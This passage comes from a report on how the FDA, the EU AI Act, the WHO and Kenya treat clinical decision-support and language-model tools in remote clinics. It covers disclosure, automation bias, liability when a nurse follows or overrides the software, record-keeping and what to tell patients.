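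FDA is still strict about urgent decisions. It holds that a professional who has to act fast is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice, so a tool for time-critical decisions fails the fourth criterion. FDA doesn't define "time-critical", but it gives examples. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke can benefit from enforcement discretion, while software that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours is a device. Software that sorts patients with chronic back pain into treatment pathways can also benefit, but not if the pain is acute and follows an injury.

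Cooley objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time, and that FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single aeronautics paper from 2004. The concern is sound despite the weak citation, since wrong advice misled clinicians in several of the newer experiments. It is less clear that urgency makes the problem worse, because those experiments didn't compare hurried clinicians with unhurried ones.

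One of FDA's examples closely matches the needs of a remote clinic. A program reads a radiologist's written findings and other information about a stroke patient, then indicates whether to transfer the patient to a major stroke centre. FDA considers the program a device even though it doesn't analyze the scan itself. The company therefore has to meet FDA's device requirements, which protects a nurse who couldn't have checked the advice in time. Those requirements could also lead fewer companies to build such tools for small markets.

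### What the company should disclose

To meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling should cover:

- what the tool is for, who should use it and on which patients
- which information it needs, how to obtain it and how good it has to be
- how the method works, in plain language, with the data behind it and the results of any validation studies
- what the tool knows about this particular patient, including any missing or unexpected values

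Companies can take another approach if it lets the professional review the advice. Gonzalez and Newberger think FDA's 2026 guidance asks for less detail than the 2022 version, partly because FDA now warns against overloading the user with information.

In the first of FDA's two examples involving recommended follow-up tests, software suggests what to do after a mammogram. The company trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, and the decision isn't urgent. But the company doesn't adequately disclose which information the software uses, whether the validation cases were independent of the training cases, or which factors led to a given recommendation. FDA considers the software a device.

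The second program suggests follow-up for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, based on their age and daily step count. It shows how the patient compares with similar people and warns if several days of data are missing. This one isn't a device. A nurse could ask the patient whether he left his step counter at home last week, which is far more useful than knowing how many cases the developers used.

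### Three tools under the rule

The table applies the criteria to a tool that reads X-rays for TB, a language model that comments on typed notes, and a sepsis alert based on typed measurements.

| | Avoids images and signals | Uses medical information | Supports the professional's judgement | Lets her review the basis | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray reader | No | No | No, if it gives a diagnosis | Makes no difference | Device |
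| Language model's second opinion | Yes | Probably | Yes for most comments | Doubtful | Unsettled |
| Sepsis alert | Yes | Yes | No | No | Device |

The X-ray reader fails at the first step, and explanation can't change that. Some newer X-ray readers are also designed for an expert to check their output. In 2026, FDA gave two generative AI tools that draft chest X-ray reports "breakthrough" status, which is meant to speed up development and review, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Both tools' drafts are for a radiologist or other physician to review, so neither tool suits a clinic that wants the software because it has no such physician.

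The sepsis alert gives a specific, urgent warning about a life-threatening condition, so the FDA counts it as a device even if a nurse typed in every measurement.

The language model is the hardest to classify because it does several jobs. A comment that a sore throat probably doesn't need an antibiotic might not be regulated, while a red alert about possible sepsis in the next patient would probably count as a device function. The FDA can regulate one function of a product and not another, but a model that answers in free text has no clear boundary between its functions.

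It is also unclear what would count as the basis of a language model's advice. The FDA wants recommendations to rest on well-understood and accepted sources, such as clinical guidelines. A tool could show the nurse the relevant guideline paragraph and the guideline's date beside its comment. If the advice comes only from what the model learned in training, the tool has no such paragraph to show, and the model's own account of its reasoning is unreliable.

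The January guidance mentions AI only in passing. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices and asked for comments. In it, FDA proposes to judge risk by how far the software directs or takes action and by how much harm a wrong output could do. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper doesn't settle which language-model functions are devices. FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency was still planning its policy in November.

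The discussion paper also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This would suit large hospitals better than remote clinics, where a dangerous fault could take years to appear in the monitoring data.

### Can a generalist review a specialist's advice?

Suppose a nurse is treating a tired patient with low blood pressure and low sodium. The tool suggests adrenal insufficiency, a rare failure of the glands that make certain hormones, and recommends starting steroids at once. It lists the findings it used and cites a guideline, but the nurse has never seen a case.

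One can reasonably argue that the list is enough. The nurse can confirm that the blood pressure is low and that the sodium result belongs to this patient. She can read the guideline and see whether he fits it. She also knows things the tool doesn't, such as that he has had diarrhoea for four days, which could explain all three findings. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* similarly argues that a professional may be better able than a patient to recognise a questionable answer and compare it with other clinical information. The fourth criterion also requires only that she can review the basis for the advice, not that she can produce the advice herself.

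The counterargument is that confirming the findings is easier than judging whether they point to this disease or to a more common one, and the nurse lacks the experience to make that judgment. The health workers in Kano, for example, could barely tell good recommendations about tests from bad ones. An explanation also can't reveal a disease that the tool failed to consider. In its discussion paper, the FDA acknowledges that some users might not spot incorrect outputs, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*. That passage is about patients, but a nurse reading about an unfamiliar disease may not do much better.

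The second argument is stronger for advice like this, and the first is stronger for advice that applies a written rule. If software warns against a certain beta-blocker because the patient has asthma, a nurse can verify the warning by checking the diagnosis in the record and the drug leaflet. Disclosure works when she can follow every step from the findings to the advice, but it helps much less when one step depends on a specialist's sense of what is likely.

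FDA's guidance allows for this distinction. In its examples of software that meets the fourth criterion, the professional has "sufficient time and training" to understand the sources. A tool that advises rural nurses on rare hormone disorders arguably fails that test, even if it would pass for hormone specialists. Lack of training can prevent a proper review as easily as lack of time, but FDA has a firm rule only about lack of time.

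Developers could test whether clinicians can independently review a tool's advice. FDA says that some developers may need usability testing to show that they meet the fourth criterion. A developer could give nurses from remote clinics 20 sound recommendations and 20 faulty ones, each with the explanation the tool would display. If the nurses accept 15 of the sound ones and 14 of the faulty ones, they can't independently review the advice, regardless of what the label discloses.

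### Europe, the WHO and Kenya

In the EU, human review is one of the duties that come with regulation and doesn't exempt a tool from it. A medical AI tool is "high-risk" under the AI Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it, according to Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026). The developer of a high-risk tool must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override its output. The organisation using the tool must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, though a clinic with one nurse may have nobody but that nurse to assign.

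These duties don't apply yet. The AI Omnibus, an amending law, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. For AI in medical devices, the start date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. For stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, it moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

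The duty may also change before it takes effect. The European Commission has proposed a reform of device law under which the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including human oversight, would no longer apply directly to medical devices. TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organisations, warns in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* that nobody knows how far the Commission would reintroduce them through other rules. Team-NB, which represents the bodies that assess devices, was less worried about a similar idea during the Omnibus talks because it expected the requirements to move into device law. Members of both groups earn money from assessing devices. In December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee backed removing the duplicate requirements, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, but the committee wants health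 institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices.

The WHO's guidance on TB screening is more practical because its safeguard is a confirmatory test rather than a person overseeing the software. A nurse can use a sputum test without knowing how to read an X-ray. But many questions put to a language model have no such test.

Kenya's device regulator held that AI Consult was outside its scope, so Penda and the researchers had to monitor the tool's safety themselves. A small clinic that set up a similar tool on its own would have neither a regulator's review nor the monitoring that Penda and the researchers provided.

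### Following wrong advice and overriding right advice

Courts in many countries ask whether a clinician did what a reasonable person with the same training would have done in the same circumstances. The details vary, and few clinicians can be sure how a court would apply this test to decisions made with software. In *Legal and regulatory pathways for telehealth and artificial intelligence*, a review of law and rural healthcare, Lamem, Alif and colleagues (2026) warn that unclear liability can deter health professionals from using telehealth. The same is probably true of decision tools.

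If a nurse gives a toddler an adult dose because the software recommended it, "the computer told me to" is a poor defence, because the right dose was on the packet. If the software missed a tumour on an X-ray that only a radiologist could have seen, blaming the nurse would make little sense, provided she used the software as intended. Most cases fall somewhere in between, and there the tool's legal status could count against her. A company that avoided device regulation because professionals can review its tool's advice could readily argue that the nurse should have caught the mistake.

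When a nurse overrides advice that turns out to be right, her decision can look worse because the record contains a warning she didn't heed. Yet it may have been a good decision. In the village example, a flag alone didn't justify a flight. Keeping all 114 flagged patients at the clinic would have been consistent with the odds, even though 16 of them were ill. A jury would hear about one of those 16, and would learn about the false alarms only if the nurse's lawyer brought them up, which is another reason for a clinic to know the predictive value of its tools.

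Fear of blame can distort care in either direction. Nurses who believe that overriding an alert is the greater legal danger will send more healthy people on long journeys, while those who believe that following the tool's advice is more dangerous will ignore tools that could have helped. Anyone who wants clinicians to keep the final say should therefore also want some protection for clinicians who use it sensibly.

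A call to a specialist would often settle the disagreement, but Lamem and colleagues note that licensing rules often restrict telehealth across regional borders, and that this affects rural patients most. A clinic should find out in advance which specialists may legally advise it.

### What to write down

When the nurse and the tool disagree about something serious, her record should make clear what she knew at the time. It should contain her own findings and plan, the tool's advice, what she did and why, and what she arranged in case she was wrong. For example:

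"The tool advised transfer for possible appendicitis. I did not send the patient because the pain has been easing since noon, the belly is soft, there is no fever, and the patient is eating. The surgeon is not reachable until 18:00. I will re-examine the patient at 16:00 and 20:00 and call for the plane if pain or fever returns."

This takes about a minute. The software should save the rest automatically, including the exact wording of the advice, the time, the version of the tool and any missing information. The version matters because a company may have replaced the tool by the time anyone asks what it recommended.

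Asking for this much detail about every alert would probably backfire, as paperwork did on the submarines. For minor advice, the nurse need only pick a reason from a short list. She should write a full note when she overrides a warning about a dangerous illness, or when she follows advice to skip a test or send someone home. The second kind of note is easy to forget because nothing seems to need explaining when she and the tool agree.

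Nurses will write more honest notes if the clinic tells them beforehand who will read the notes and why. If a nurse remembers something later, she should add it as a new entry with its own date and time, because editing the original note could make all of it look unreliable.

### What to tell the patient

A notice in the waiting room is probably enough for a program that checks doses, since patients don't need a conversation about every piece of software. The notice should also say whether the clinic sends patients' information to a company's servers. Lamem and colleagues list consent and privacy among the unresolved legal problems of telehealth, especially where people have little experience with digital technology, so staff should be ready to explain the notice aloud.

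If a tool's advice could change an important decision, the nurse should tell the patient that software contributed, what it recommended and whether she agrees with it. The patient is the one who would board the plane or lose a week's wages. The nurse could say, "The program flagged your X-ray. Here, about one in seven people with that result have the disease. I don't think you need to fly out today, but I want to see you again on Thursday, and sooner if you cough up blood."

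The nurse should give the patient her own recommendation as well as the tool's. If he hears only that she and the tool disagree, he has to settle a medical question with even less training than she has. If he still wants the flight after hearing her reasons, that should count in favour of sending him, because the burden of the journey is mostly his to judge.
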